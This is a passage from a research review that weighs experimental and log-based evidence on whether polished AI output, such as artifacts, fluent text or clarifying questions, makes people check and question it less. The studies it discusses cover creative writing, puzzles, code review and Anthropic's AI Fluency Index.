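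Architects seem to share Wong's intuition. For *Assessing the Effect of Non-Photorealistic Rendered Images in CAD* (1996), Schumann, Strothotte and colleagues sent a questionnaire to architects and architecture students in Germany, and 54 replied. The questionnaire showed the same computer model of a building as a pencil-like sketch, a precise line plot and a shaded image. Respondents rated the sketch most likely to stimulate discussion and changes, and 69% said they would draw changes directly onto it, compared with 33% for the shaded image.

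Nobody in that survey changed the building. Respondents were also about as willing to describe a change, point to it or draw it on another sheet with one image as with the other. The gap in drawing directly on the image may therefore have more to do with where people feel comfortable drawing than with how critical they are, since a shaded image leaves little blank space.

Meyer and Bederson (1998), in *Does A Sketchy Appearance Influence Drawing Behavior?*, found that people drew diagrams faster when the program gave their lines a wavy, sketch-like style than when it gave them straight ones. That suggests a rough look makes people less fussy, but the study measured how fast people made something of their own, which is a different task from criticising someone else's work.

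Yeung and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Walker, Takayama and Landay that found no difference in how well people identified usability problems in rough and polished designs, on paper and on a computer. Identifying problems is closer to questioning a design than to revising it. The two experiments would be consistent if polish discourages people from changing a design but doesn't stop them from seeing what is wrong with it. The results might also differ because people in the 2002 experiment could click through the computer versions, and using a design may reveal faults that looking at it does not.

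### Deliberately rough text

In *Ai.llude*, Zhou and Sterman (2024) tried to encourage rewriting by making a language model's text less finished. Twenty-seven creative writers each wrote a short story, usually for about an hour, in an editor that offered two kinds of suggestion from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. One kind continued the story in fluent prose. The other strung together four unrelated fragments: a plot turn, a detail of the setting, something happening in the background and a jokey continuation. Each fragment was readable, but together they made no sense, so a writer had to rework the text to use it.

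On average, 60% of the words in a fluent suggestion stayed in the final story, compared with 16% for a rough one. Writers made an average of 444 edits (insertions and deletions) to the fluent suggestions and 795 to the rough ones.

These differences are large, but they don't show that a finished look reduces revision, because the rough text was also worse. Writers called it messy and incoherent and felt more need to rewrite it. They may have revised the polished text less because it had fewer problems to fix.

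The two kinds of suggestion also gave writers different amounts to choose from. A writer who kept one fragment word for word and deleted the other three would keep about 25% of the text without rewriting anything. Much of the fall from 60% to 16% could therefore come from choosing between fragments rather than rewriting them. Some writers valued the fragments because they could compare several directions for the plot.

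The edit count has a similar problem. Zhou and Sterman counted every insertion and deletion between the first and last surviving words of a suggestion. One writer took a fluent suggestion about arriving at a diner for a blind date and inserted a long passage in the middle about a pager message and a lifelong nemesis. All of it counted as editing the suggestion, although most of it was new story. Four disconnected fragments presumably leave more gaps for such insertions than a fluent suggestion does.

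Writers also chose which kind of suggestion to request. Several asked for fluent text when they were stuck and wanted to get moving, and for fragments when they wanted ideas. Someone who wants to get moving will probably edit less, whatever the text looks like. The writers rewrote the rough text more, but when Zhou and Sterman asked how much they had read and thought about the suggestions, their answers did not differ significantly between the two kinds.

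An early version of the tool came closer to changing only how finished the text looked. It removed punctuation and capital letters, which produced long run-on sentences. People in the pilot found these too hard to read and understand, so Zhou and Sterman dropped the idea. Anyone who studies rough text will face the same difficulty, because a reader who changes a confusing sentence may be reacting to the confusion rather than the lack of polish.

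### The way text appears on screen

A later experiment did keep the words the same. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) asked 297 people to imagine that they were writing stories or business documents. Each person read the start of ten passages and clicked a button to add a prepared continuation to each. The text appeared in order at 160, 600 or 6,000 words per minute, or backwards or scrambled at 600. The researchers paired passages with display styles at random, so differences in the writing could not explain differences in the ratings.

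People still thought some versions were better written. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the text's quality at 0.96 when it appeared at the medium speed, 0.89 at the slow speed and 0.82 at the fast one. The backwards and scrambled versions scored 0.67 and 0.61, and people trusted the tool less when it displayed text in those ways. In their comments, some described the content as if it had changed. One person said slow text gave the illusion of a computer using more power, and others thought fast text lacked depth or scrambled text was more creative.

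So presentation can change how good identical words seem, as any theory about polish requires. But the effect on quality was small. Presentation style accounted for only about 2% of the variation in quality ratings, compared with 19% for reading comfort. The effect also didn't fit well with the idea that text seems finished when it arrives all at once. The fastest text would have seemed to appear almost instantly, and people rated it slightly below the medium-speed version. Visitors to the French government chatbot site similarly preferred answers that appeared gradually.

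Zhou and colleagues did not measure revising or checking. Participants could not edit the continuation and had no stake in whether it was sound. The closest measure of acceptance was a question about whether they would use the tool, and their answers did not differ significantly among the three normal reading-order speeds. All five versions also looked identical once the text had finished appearing. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the effects of how text arrives, but very little about how a finished document affects someone deciding whether to work on it.

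### An exchange that makes an answer seem settled

The clarifying-question experiment did measure what people did after getting an answer, but it didn't vary how polished the answers were. Zheng and colleagues built both groups' answers from the same pool of paragraphs, using the same template and keeping each to about 200 words. Both groups also watched about ten seconds of simulated searching before the answer appeared. Only one group answered two clarifying questions before that.

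The effects on behaviour were moderate. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Zheng and colleagues estimated that the questions cut review time by 23% and the time people spent deciding whether to accept the answer and writing any request for changes by 27%. In a comparison of each person's averages, these two gaps were 0.54 and 0.42 standard deviations, and unchanged acceptance rose by 0.38.

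Quality was not quite constant here either. Each answer covered three smaller decisions, and the person preferred one of two options for each. Without questions, the software picked at random, so an average of 1.5 of the three paragraphs matched what the person wanted. With questions, two paragraphs always matched and the third matched half the time, for an average of 2.5. The better fit may explain some of the extra acceptance, even of flawed answers, since a person who misses the flaw will still prefer the answer that fits her taste.

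A comparison within the group that answered questions is more revealing. In one task, the person had to choose earbuds for cycling, and the instructions said that they must let in outside sound. The assistant asked whether she cared more that the earbuds couldn't fall off or that they fit in a pocket. If she said that they mustn't fall off, the flawed answer recommended a pair with hooks over the ears, and mentioned that their sealed tips and noise cancelling block the sound of traffic. This pair matched the preference she had just given but didn't meet the requirement that mattered for her safety.

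People kept the flawed paragraph 72% of the time when the assistant had asked about that decision, and 59% of the time when it had not. They named the error 23% of the time when it had asked and 37% when it had not. For each of the 18 errors, the assistant had asked some people about the decision and not others, so the gaps don't arise because some errors were easier to spot. Each percentage comes from only 90 responses, but both differences were statistically significant.

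People who received no questions kept the flawed paragraph 57% of the time and named the error in 38% of cases. Among people who did receive questions, the figures were almost the same for decisions the assistant had not asked about, which suggests that the questions had little effect on how closely people checked those decisions. People more often missed errors that were next to something they had already discussed.

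Zheng and colleagues explain this by grounding, the process in which people use questions and replies to establish that they understand each other well enough to carry on a conversation. When the assistant asks about earbuds and then recommends a pair that stays on, the cyclist may feel that the earbuds are dealt with, even though the exchange settled only her preference. Consistent with this explanation, people who had answered questions reported fewer requirements and preferences to keep track of, with an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for those who had not.

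Familiarity with the topic may instead explain much of the shorter review time, but it explains the missed errors much less well. Someone who has been thinking about a topic should be at least as good at spotting mistakes in it, and these people were worse.

The familiarity explanation could still hold if people look for the option they chose and skip the rest of the paragraph. But this is very close to the grounding explanation, since in both cases people check whether the assistant listened and neglect to check whether it was right. The timings can't distinguish between the two explanations because Zheng and colleagues timed the review of each response as a whole, and every response after questions mixed two decisions that the assistant had asked about with one that it had not.

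Personal fit is a stronger alternative explanation. Flawed paragraphs always matched the person's preference when they covered a decision the assistant had asked about, but only half the time when they covered the other decision. Someone who wants a leisurely lunch will probably look again at a recommendation for a place with a counter and no seats, and may then notice that the place opens too late. Zheng and colleagues suspect that fit and grounding both contribute.

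An experiment could distinguish these explanations without much difficulty. One group could answer the two questions in a survey that the assistant never sees, which would make the topics familiar without any exchange. Another could receive answers that match preferences they had entered in a profile weeks earlier, which would provide the fit without a recent discussion. Grounding would be the best explanation if people missed more errors only after a live exchange, whereas fit would be the best explanation if the profile group missed just as many.

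Whichever explanation is right, the experiment is about whether an answer seems settled, and all the answers looked equally polished. The result makes it more plausible that a cue unrelated to an answer's correctness can reduce checking, but it can't show whether headings and a summary table are such a cue.

### The same content with a different finish

A clean test would present one report, such as the water team's four scenarios, in two formats. The polished version would have titles, headings and a summary table, and would open in a document pane. The rough version would be plain text in the chat, with the same sentences in the same order and the table's entries written out as lines. Keeping the wording the same would avoid the problem Zhou and Sterman had with their run-on sentences. A second experiment could compare fluent and clumsy prose, once independent readers had confirmed that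 both versions made the same claims and were equally easy to understand.

Everyone would use the same editor, which would format each edit to match the surrounding text so that corrections never spoiled the look of the page. Each person would see only one version because, as with the web forms, people who saw both might guess what the experimenters were hoping for.

Half of the people with each version would get a sound report and half would get a flawed one, so that polish and quality varied separately. Another group would get no report and would work out scenarios from scratch. If people in this group often considered a third uncertainty and people with either version of the report rarely did, then having an answer would have narrowed their thinking, regardless of its polish.

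The researchers would record edits and follow-up requests until each person chose to stop. They would then ask each person to list any doubts about the report, including doubts they hadn't acted on, which the web-form experiment could have missed. If readers of the polished report made fewer edits but listed as many doubts, polish would have reduced revising but not questioning.

The clarifying-question results give a rough idea of how many people such a test would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in review time, researchers would need about 100 people with each version. They would need about 550 readers of the flawed report in each format to have the same chance of detecting a drop from 38% to 30% in the share who named a planted error, the gap that Zheng and colleagues observed but could not distinguish from chance. An experiment of the usual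 size could therefore show that people spend less time on polished text but leave open whether they miss more of its errors.

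## Which errors get through, and do people notice that they have stopped checking?

People miss many of the errors that experimenters plant in AI answers, and they tend to feel about as sure when they miss an error as when they catch one. These experiments don't show that polish causes people to miss errors, because none of them presented the same wrong answer in both a rough and a finished form. They measure the effect of being given a plausible, ready-made answer.

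### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Web pages rarely mention such details, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost every answer wrong. Following the AI was therefore rarely sensible, unlike in most research on reliance, where the AI is often right. People could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

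In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% among people who could ask the model. In a repeat that used stored wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. Whether people had asked for the advice made little difference. In the last experiment the model's answer appeared automatically, and people with no money at stake declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

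People with access to the model answered more questions but got fewer right. In the three experiments that scored correctness, again with no money at stake, people answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Since the number of correct answers fell, the advice can't have only filled gaps in people's knowledge. Some people must have accepted the model's wrong answers in place of correct ones they had or could have reached.

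Participants rated their confidence in only one of the experiments. Their average rating was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Among those who earned money for correct answers, the average rose from 37.7 to 73.5.

These results don't measure how often chatbots mislead people, because the researchers used trick questions. Some stronger models they tried often got most of the questions right. Nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same extent when the advice is usually correct, though that would mostly be a good thing.

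### How often do people follow wrong advice?

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. In three experiments with 1,372 people, they set seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers, like the bat-and-ball problem. People could consult a chatbot or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

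News stories have reported that people accepted either 73% or 80% of the wrong answers. The first experiment alone gives 79.8%, and pooling all three gives 73.2%, including people who had a 30-second time limit and people who received money and feedback. In the pooled data, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

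Both figures count only the puzzles on which people opened the chat. In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of all such puzzles. Even 42% overstates the harm, because the chatbot gave the wrong answer that tempts people anyway, and people with no chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong.

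Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives a better idea of the harm. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with it solved 31.5% when its answer was wrong, so wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. If having the chatbot made no difference when people left it closed, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the 52.8% of puzzles where they opened it, which is a serious effect but far below 80%.

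Correct advice raised accuracy to 71.0%, so an assistant that was wrong about half the time left people slightly more accurate on average, at about 51%. Their confidence rose from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100, a larger increase than in their accuracy, and it did not fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers.

The first experiment also gives weak support to Kruglanski's idea of a need for closure. People who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring it were more likely to adopt the chatbot's answer once they had asked for it, but the association was only just statistically significant and was one of many that Shaw and Nave tested. Trust in AI was a stronger predictor.

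### Money and feedback

If people follow wrong advice because they don't make the effort to think, paying them for correct answers should help, and in one experiment it helped a little. Marcoccia and colleagues offered ten cents for each correct answer, took away ten cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for "I don't know". In the experiment that repeated this rule before every question, people with AI asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake. They answered "I don't know" to 8% of the questions instead of 2%, and got 16% right instead of 11%. But people without AI who faced the same stakes answered "I don't know" to 41%.

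At those rates, people with AI lost about six cents per question and people without it lost about half a cent. The people with AI may still have cared about the money. Under this rule, answering makes money on average whenever an answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In the earlier experiment, people with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100. If that rating is roughly a probability, answering made sense given what they believed.

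In the stopping rule p × d × L > c, payment raises L, the loss from a missed error. It does not directly change p, the chance that there is an error, and a confident wrong answer may have made people think p was low. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity to do so. The gain from payment partly supports this, but most of the effect on "I don't know" answers remained when people were paid. Motivation could explain the whole effect only if ten cents was too little, and the researchers did not try larger sums.

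Feedback, unlike money, gives people information about p. Shaw and Nave combined the two in their third experiment. Some people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers (92% against 88%), so they had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

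Money and feedback seem to have made people think harder about everything, since the people who received them also did better without the chatbot. On the one puzzle that everyone had to solve unaided, they scored 64.2%, against 42.4% for the other group. On puzzles with wrong advice available, the scores were 45.5% and 30.7%. So the people with money and feedback fell 19 points short of their unaided score, and the others fell 12 points short. The difference between those shortfalls could be chance, but there is no sign that money and feedback reduced the damage from wrong advice.

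*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of feedback separately. People discussed science, logic and probability questions with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. When they never saw it, the figures were 38% and 48%. Without feedback, people showed no sign of having worked out whether their assistant was consistently right or consistently wrong.

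Even feedback had a limited effect. In the first experiment, people who had just seen an assistant get all four of its questions wrong still agreed with it 61% of the time on a fifth, which was always one they had felt unsure about. Across all groups in that experiment, a single conversation raised average confidence on this question from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. These assistants had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, so an ordinary chatbot would probably have had less influence.

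### What people check, and what they miss

A person can rework a short puzzle from scratch, but delegated work is usually longer. Two studies of programmers record what people look at when they review such work.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result. The functions were short, and half the assertions were wrong. The programmers approved 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but leaned towards approval.

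One bad assertion was about a function that lists the elements two lists share. The assertion reads plausibly and works for most inputs, but fails when the first list contains a duplicate. Ten more programmers thought aloud while judging such assertions, and they often compared each clause with the function's written description. This works well for finding clauses that contradict the description, but poorly for finding ones that sound right and fail on an unusual input.

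Some assertions came with an AI-written comment explaining them, but the comments did not improve accuracy overall. Programmers who read a comment that misdescribed the assertion were less accurate than those who read an exact one, and more confident than those who saw no comment (4.25 against 3.99). Of the experiments, this one comes closest to showing that adding something to an output can raise confidence without improving judgement. But a misleading comment adds false information as well as making the output look more complete, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of looking finished.

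In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each to do with a coding agent, a system that edits the program file directly. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in some it visibly failed the automatic checks that people had to run before handing in their work, and in the rest it had a silent defect, which passed those checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

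People fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the mandatory checks, so they had not simply skipped checking.

| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the mandatory checks and missed the defect | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example, and missed it | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not one that would expose the defect | 5 |
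| Produced output that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

The largest group of failures came from checks that could not have found the fault. In one task, code that added up gym members' charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or carefully testing a cancelled charge might not expose this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the code would return the amount of the charge instead of zero.

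Nine of the 12 people who faced the refund defect fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed a defect in a program that was meant to merge overlapping classes in the same room but also merged back-to-back ones, such as a class ending at ten o'clock and another starting at ten. These rates are rough with 12 people per task, but the gap makes sense. Anyone who thinks about refunds expects them to be subtracted, whereas the second defect shows only if somebody tries back-to-back classes. The uncertainty missing from the water team's report is even harder to catch, because nothing in the report looks wrong and the team can't run it with a different input.

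More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Feeling sure and feeling thorough

The programmers were almost as confident when they had left a silent defect in the code as when they had fixed it. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect survived, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. Dissanayake and colleagues then showed them how their solutions had done. The share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, while average confidence barely changed. People made extra checks as often as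 before, but the checks were better targeted. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

Shaw and Nave found that a ten-point rise in people's confidence about a puzzle went with 22% higher odds that they had solved it. But average confidence did not differ detectably between puzzles where the chatbot gave correct advice and puzzles where it gave wrong advice, so confidence was a poor guide to whether the chatbot had erred.

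In the coding experiment, people also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions after each task, and this rating was more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect but missed the other rated themselves almost one point more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they fixed the defect. Comparing ratings between people revealed little, because people use such scales differently.

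So people may have some sense that they checked less than usual, without letting that lower their confidence in the result. But they gave the ratings after finishing each task, so a simpler explanation is that finding a defect could have made them feel thorough.

Before the experiment, the researchers also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who differed in how much they noticed when they stopped checking. One knew when they were not checking and called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Another said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Knowingly skipping checks can be a reasonable choice. One of the programmers said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the work had been more important.

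### Why more prompting is not always more questioning

One of the 12 interviewees described long conversations with AI made up mainly of "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". During the experiment, a programmer copied the task's instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases. This leaves the agent to decide what might be wrong, which is the most important part of the evaluation. If an agent's code doesn't subtract refunds, the tests it writes may well leave out refunds too.

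Another programmer noticed that the supplied example never tried the same word in different capitalisation, although the requirements covered it, and ran that case, which failed. One well-chosen test was enough, which a count of messages would not show. Programmers who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of their time on the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They presumably spent some of that time reading and thinking, though there is no way to confirm this from the logs.

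Questioning an answer may not expose its errors if people put their questions only to the model that gave it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who worked with a model on three tasks. They planted errors in the model's answers and told it to stand by them. In one task, people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, and one version was set on the moon. The researchers identified a group of nine people who paused for a long time and then typed and deleted text in the chat. They asked questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?", yet their final rankings still relied heavily on the model's faulty ranking. One participant described raising disagreements with the model and added that "it convinced me".

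These people questioned the output, but they had no evidence from anywhere else, and the model would never change its answer, so nothing they asked it could have produced the correction. The design therefore makes questioning within the chat look less useful than it often is, since many models will drop a claim when a user challenges it, sometimes even a correct one.

The recordings also showed more ordinary signs of overreliance. In a trip-planning task, people who kept more of the planted errors tended to paste long passages five or six times a minute. Those who kept fewer pasted one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. In that task and another, only people who did not rely heavily on the model spent a stretch at the start reading the instructions.

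These are correlations, and Liu and colleagues selected them from a much larger set of patterns their software found. Participants also had 15 minutes per task and instructions to use the model, both of which encourage copying.

### What a visible failure changes

When the agent's code failed the automatic checks, programmers readily found the fault. The stopping rule explains this without assuming that their alertness changed. A failed check makes a fault almost certain, and in this experiment a comment beside it described what had gone wrong, so the fault was easy to find and another look was clearly worth the effort.

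It is less clear whether the visible failure made people more careful afterwards. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This suggests that one apparent success was enough to make people less careful again, but the second figure comes from only six people. Overall, people caught about 40% of silent defects, whether these came before or after the visible failure in a round.

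If the drop is real, it was an understandable mistake by the programmers. Code with a silent defect passes the automatic checks just as correct code does, so they could learn almost nothing from the pass in the middle task about whether the agent was still making errors that the checks could not catch.

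## Does the pattern appear in everyday use?

Experimenters choose the tasks and plant the errors, so their results may not apply to how people use AI in their own work. The most relevant data on ordinary use come from the *AI Fluency Index* by Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude. It compared conversations where the model produced an artifact with conversations where it did not. People revised more and questioned less when there was an artifact. It is much harder to tell whether the artifacts' finished look contributed to this.

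### More revising, less questioning

The Index starts from 24 behaviours that two professors, Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller, developed with Anthropic as signs that someone is using AI safely and well. Eleven of them can show up in a chat. Anthropic had a Claude model classify each of the eleven as present or absent in each of 9,830 conversations from one week, so someone who challenged one sentence counts the same as someone who challenged every claim.

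Claude produced artifacts in 1,209 of the conversations.

| Behaviour | With artifacts | Without artifacts | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterates and refines | 94.1% | 84.5% | +9.7 |
| Clarifies the goal | 64.0% | 49.3% | +14.7 |
| Provides examples | 52.9% | 39.5% | +13.4 |
| Specifies a format | 42.8% | 28.3% | +14.5 |
| Identifies missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% | −5.2 |
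| Questions reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% | −3.1 |
| Checks facts | 5.5% | 9.2% | −3.7 |

(Two of the differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

The last three gaps are small in absolute terms but fairly large relative to the rates without artifacts. Fact-checking was about 40% less common with artifacts, identifying missing context 25% less common, and questioning reasoning 19% less common. With this many conversations, none of these gaps is likely to be due to chance.

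But people rarely checked facts in either group. They did so in about 9 in 100 conversations without artifacts and 5 or 6 in 100 with them. Even if artifacts caused the whole difference, they would explain only a small part of why people so rarely check facts in chats.

More importantly, users iterated more in artifact conversations but questioned Claude's reasoning less. Across the whole sample, they questioned it in 17.9% of the conversations where they iterated and in 3.2% of the rest. Given how often users iterated in artifact conversations, the same pattern would have put questioning at about 17%, but the actual rate was 13%. A researcher who measured only iteration would have concluded that artifacts make people more engaged.

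The figures also imply that in at least 81% of artifact conversations, people refined the output without once questioning the reasoning.

This makes Anthropic's advice about "staying in the conversation" less convincing. Anthropic recommends it because iteration is the strongest correlate of the other ten behaviours, but a difficult task could lead people both to iterate and to question the output. If so, telling people to iterate more might only produce more requests about formatting. Anthropic acknowledges that its findings are correlational and plans to study whether encouraging iteration leads to more evaluation.

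### Explanations other than polish

Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished if it looks finished, but the Index did not measure how finished anything looked. It counted a rough script as an artifact because it is code, but presumably not a well-formatted answer in the chat. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* calls the pattern the "artifact effect" but warns that the data are correlational. Some press coverage made stronger claims. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote in its headline that polished output "makes users less likely to check for errors", and in the article that people check less the more polished the output looks, although Anthropic never compared more polished artifacts with less polished ones.

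Anthropic offers two other explanations, both plausible. The first is that people use artifacts for different tasks. Suppose two-fifths of the artifact conversations were about tasks like games and page layouts, with no facts to check, and people checked facts in the rest at the usual rate of 9.2%. The overall rate would then be 5.5%, which is what Anthropic found. Task differences explain the other two gaps less easily, since a page layout can also be based on bad reasoning or be unsuited to the people who will use it.

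The second is that people check artifacts outside the chat, for example by running code or showing a draft to a colleague. This alone could produce the whole pattern. A user who runs a program, finds that a button does nothing and asks Claude to fix it has tested the output, but a classifier would probably record the request as iteration and might not record any questioning. In the experiments with defective code, programmers who caught a silent defect spent more of their time not typing, so a transcript with few messages is weak evidence that the user didn't check the output.

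People who wanted artifacts gave Claude more explanation at the start, so there may have been less missing context for them to point out. Anthropic does not discuss this third possibility. Similarly, the Index's chart describes questioning as something users do "when AI reasoning doesn't hold up", which is possible only if the reasoning is bad. Anthropic says the low rates of evaluation it found are noteworthy because Claude struggles most with complex tasks, but it gives no figures on whether the artifacts contained more errors than the chat answers.

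The Index reports all artifacts together, but Anthropic could test some of this by separating them by type in its existing data. If people were checking the output outside the conversation, the drop in questioning should be largest for code and interactive tools, which they can run, and smaller for documents. An equally large drop for documents full of factual claims would be harder to explain unless the finished look of the output also reduced questioning.

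The sample also leaves out anyone who took the first reply and left, because Anthropic kept only conversations with several exchanges. It therefore excludes the water team and most other cases where people accepted the output unchanged, which is the behaviour a finished look should encourage most. The real gap could be larger than the one in the Index if people are especially likely to leave after a single reply when it is a document. It could also be smaller, because people leave after short chat answers as well.

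Anthropic checked that the results were similar from day to day and across six languages. This makes a fluke less likely, but it doesn't rule out a consistent error, such as a classifier labeling a certain kind of question as a request. Anthropic gives no figure for how often its classifiers agreed with human readers.

The text of the original report dates the conversations to January 2026, but Anthropic's footnote gave the dates as 20–26 January 2025. The footnote in a later copy gives the year as 2026, so 2025 was probably a typing error.

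Anthropic has since extended the Index in *Getting good at Claude*, which uses the same eleven behaviours and covers more than 50,000 conversations, including some from its programming tool Claude Code and from Claude Cowork. The larger sample makes the results less subject to chance, but it still doesn't include what people do after they close the chat.

The behaviours may also become harder to interpret as the products change. According to *Anthropic's approach to teaching and learning AI*, Claude now asks for details that users once had to volunteer, such as who a document is for. A user who volunteers less context may therefore be waiting to be asked. Anthropic's education team has also shifted its emphasis from specific behaviours towards general habits, such as "verify in proportion to the stakes". By that standard, it is fine not to question the code for a birthday quiz.

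### Failures that users don't mention

An outside study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), applied a similar method to ChatGPT conversations. It used a Claude model to rate how skilfully each user worked with the AI in about 27,000 English conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. Passive acceptance was the strongest sign of a low rating. Repeated refinement was typical of high ratings and almost absent from low ones.

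Other models then looked for failures, including "invisible" ones, where the conversation seems to end well but the answer missed what the user needed. The least skilled users had failures in 24% of their conversations, and 86% of those failures were invisible. The most skilled users had failures in 64% of theirs, but only 22% of those were invisible. Multiplying the two rates for each group gives a smaller contrast, with invisible failures in about 21% of all conversations for the least skilled users and about 14% for the most skilled.

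Part of this difference comes from the method. Failures become visible largely because users object to them, and objecting also helps a user earn a high rating. The skilled users also had harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 out of 5 compared with 1.5.

Potts and Sudhof treat refining an answer and critically assessing it as parts of one "augmentative" style, which they found in 93% of the most skilled users' conversations. On the Index, someone can score well on refinement while assessing very little, which is a reason to treat the two activities separately. Potts and Sudhof did not compare artifacts with other output.

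### What programmers say about polished code

On many teams, programmers review each other's changes before adding them to a shared program, which gives them a regular occasion to question AI output. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, July 2026) analyses what programmers write about reviewing code from AI agents. The researchers collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads and drew a random sample of 3,100 relevant ones from 2025 and 2026. They used language models to label the passages, then used the labels to build a theory of how agents affect review.

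Code from agents tends to be clean and to follow the usual conventions, and some writers think this polish makes reviewers less careful. One warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Another wrote that reviewers approve code faster when it looks professional.

The comments also contain the idea that a plausible mistake is harder to spot even for a reviewer who is paying full attention. In the stopping rule p × d × L > c, this would mean that d, the chance that a review finds the flaw, really is low. That is easy to confuse with the first idea, that polish makes people think p, the chance of a flaw, is low. If d really is low, telling reviewers to be suspicious of polished code will help less than giving them better tests.

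One programmer described treating AI like a very confident but only moderately competent junior developer and reading every line "like it's a puzzle". Agarwal and colleagues propose that this kind of scepticism makes reviews deeper and slower, and can offset the effect of polish.

Comments like these show what people think goes wrong and suggest what to test, but they can't establish how often it happens. A reviewer who missed a bug and never found out can't report it, and some of the complaints are about other people, such as senior colleagues who approve too quickly. Some of the articles come from companies that sell tools for the problem they describe, and a language model may have written some of the posts. Agarwal and colleagues say that they studied what people write rather than what they do, and they present the claim about polish as a hypothesis.

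Evidence from records of actual reviews is mixed. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, over seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

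Yu and colleagues think reviewers were getting used to the agents and inspecting less. They argue that people who had merely learned to trust the code would approve more of it but inspect it just as closely. But they measured inspection by comments, and reviewers mostly comment when they see something to fix. If the agents improved, careful reviewers would also approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule out improvement in the agents.

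Agarwal and colleagues found what looks like the opposite trend in their own GitHub data. The share of accepted agent-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written code. They think this conflicts with Yu and colleagues' findings, but both could be true. A team can start reviewing every change but review each one less carefully, and the two studies cover mostly different months.

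Neither set of records provides much evidence about the effect of polish. If reviewers do become less careful over dozens of reviews, that is closer to automation complacency than to the effect of a finality cue.

### Confidence in AI and critical thinking

The conversation logs and review records can't show why people stopped, but researchers can at least ask them in a survey. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) from Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly to describe recent examples of that use. The participants gave 936 usable examples and said they had thought critically in 59% of them.

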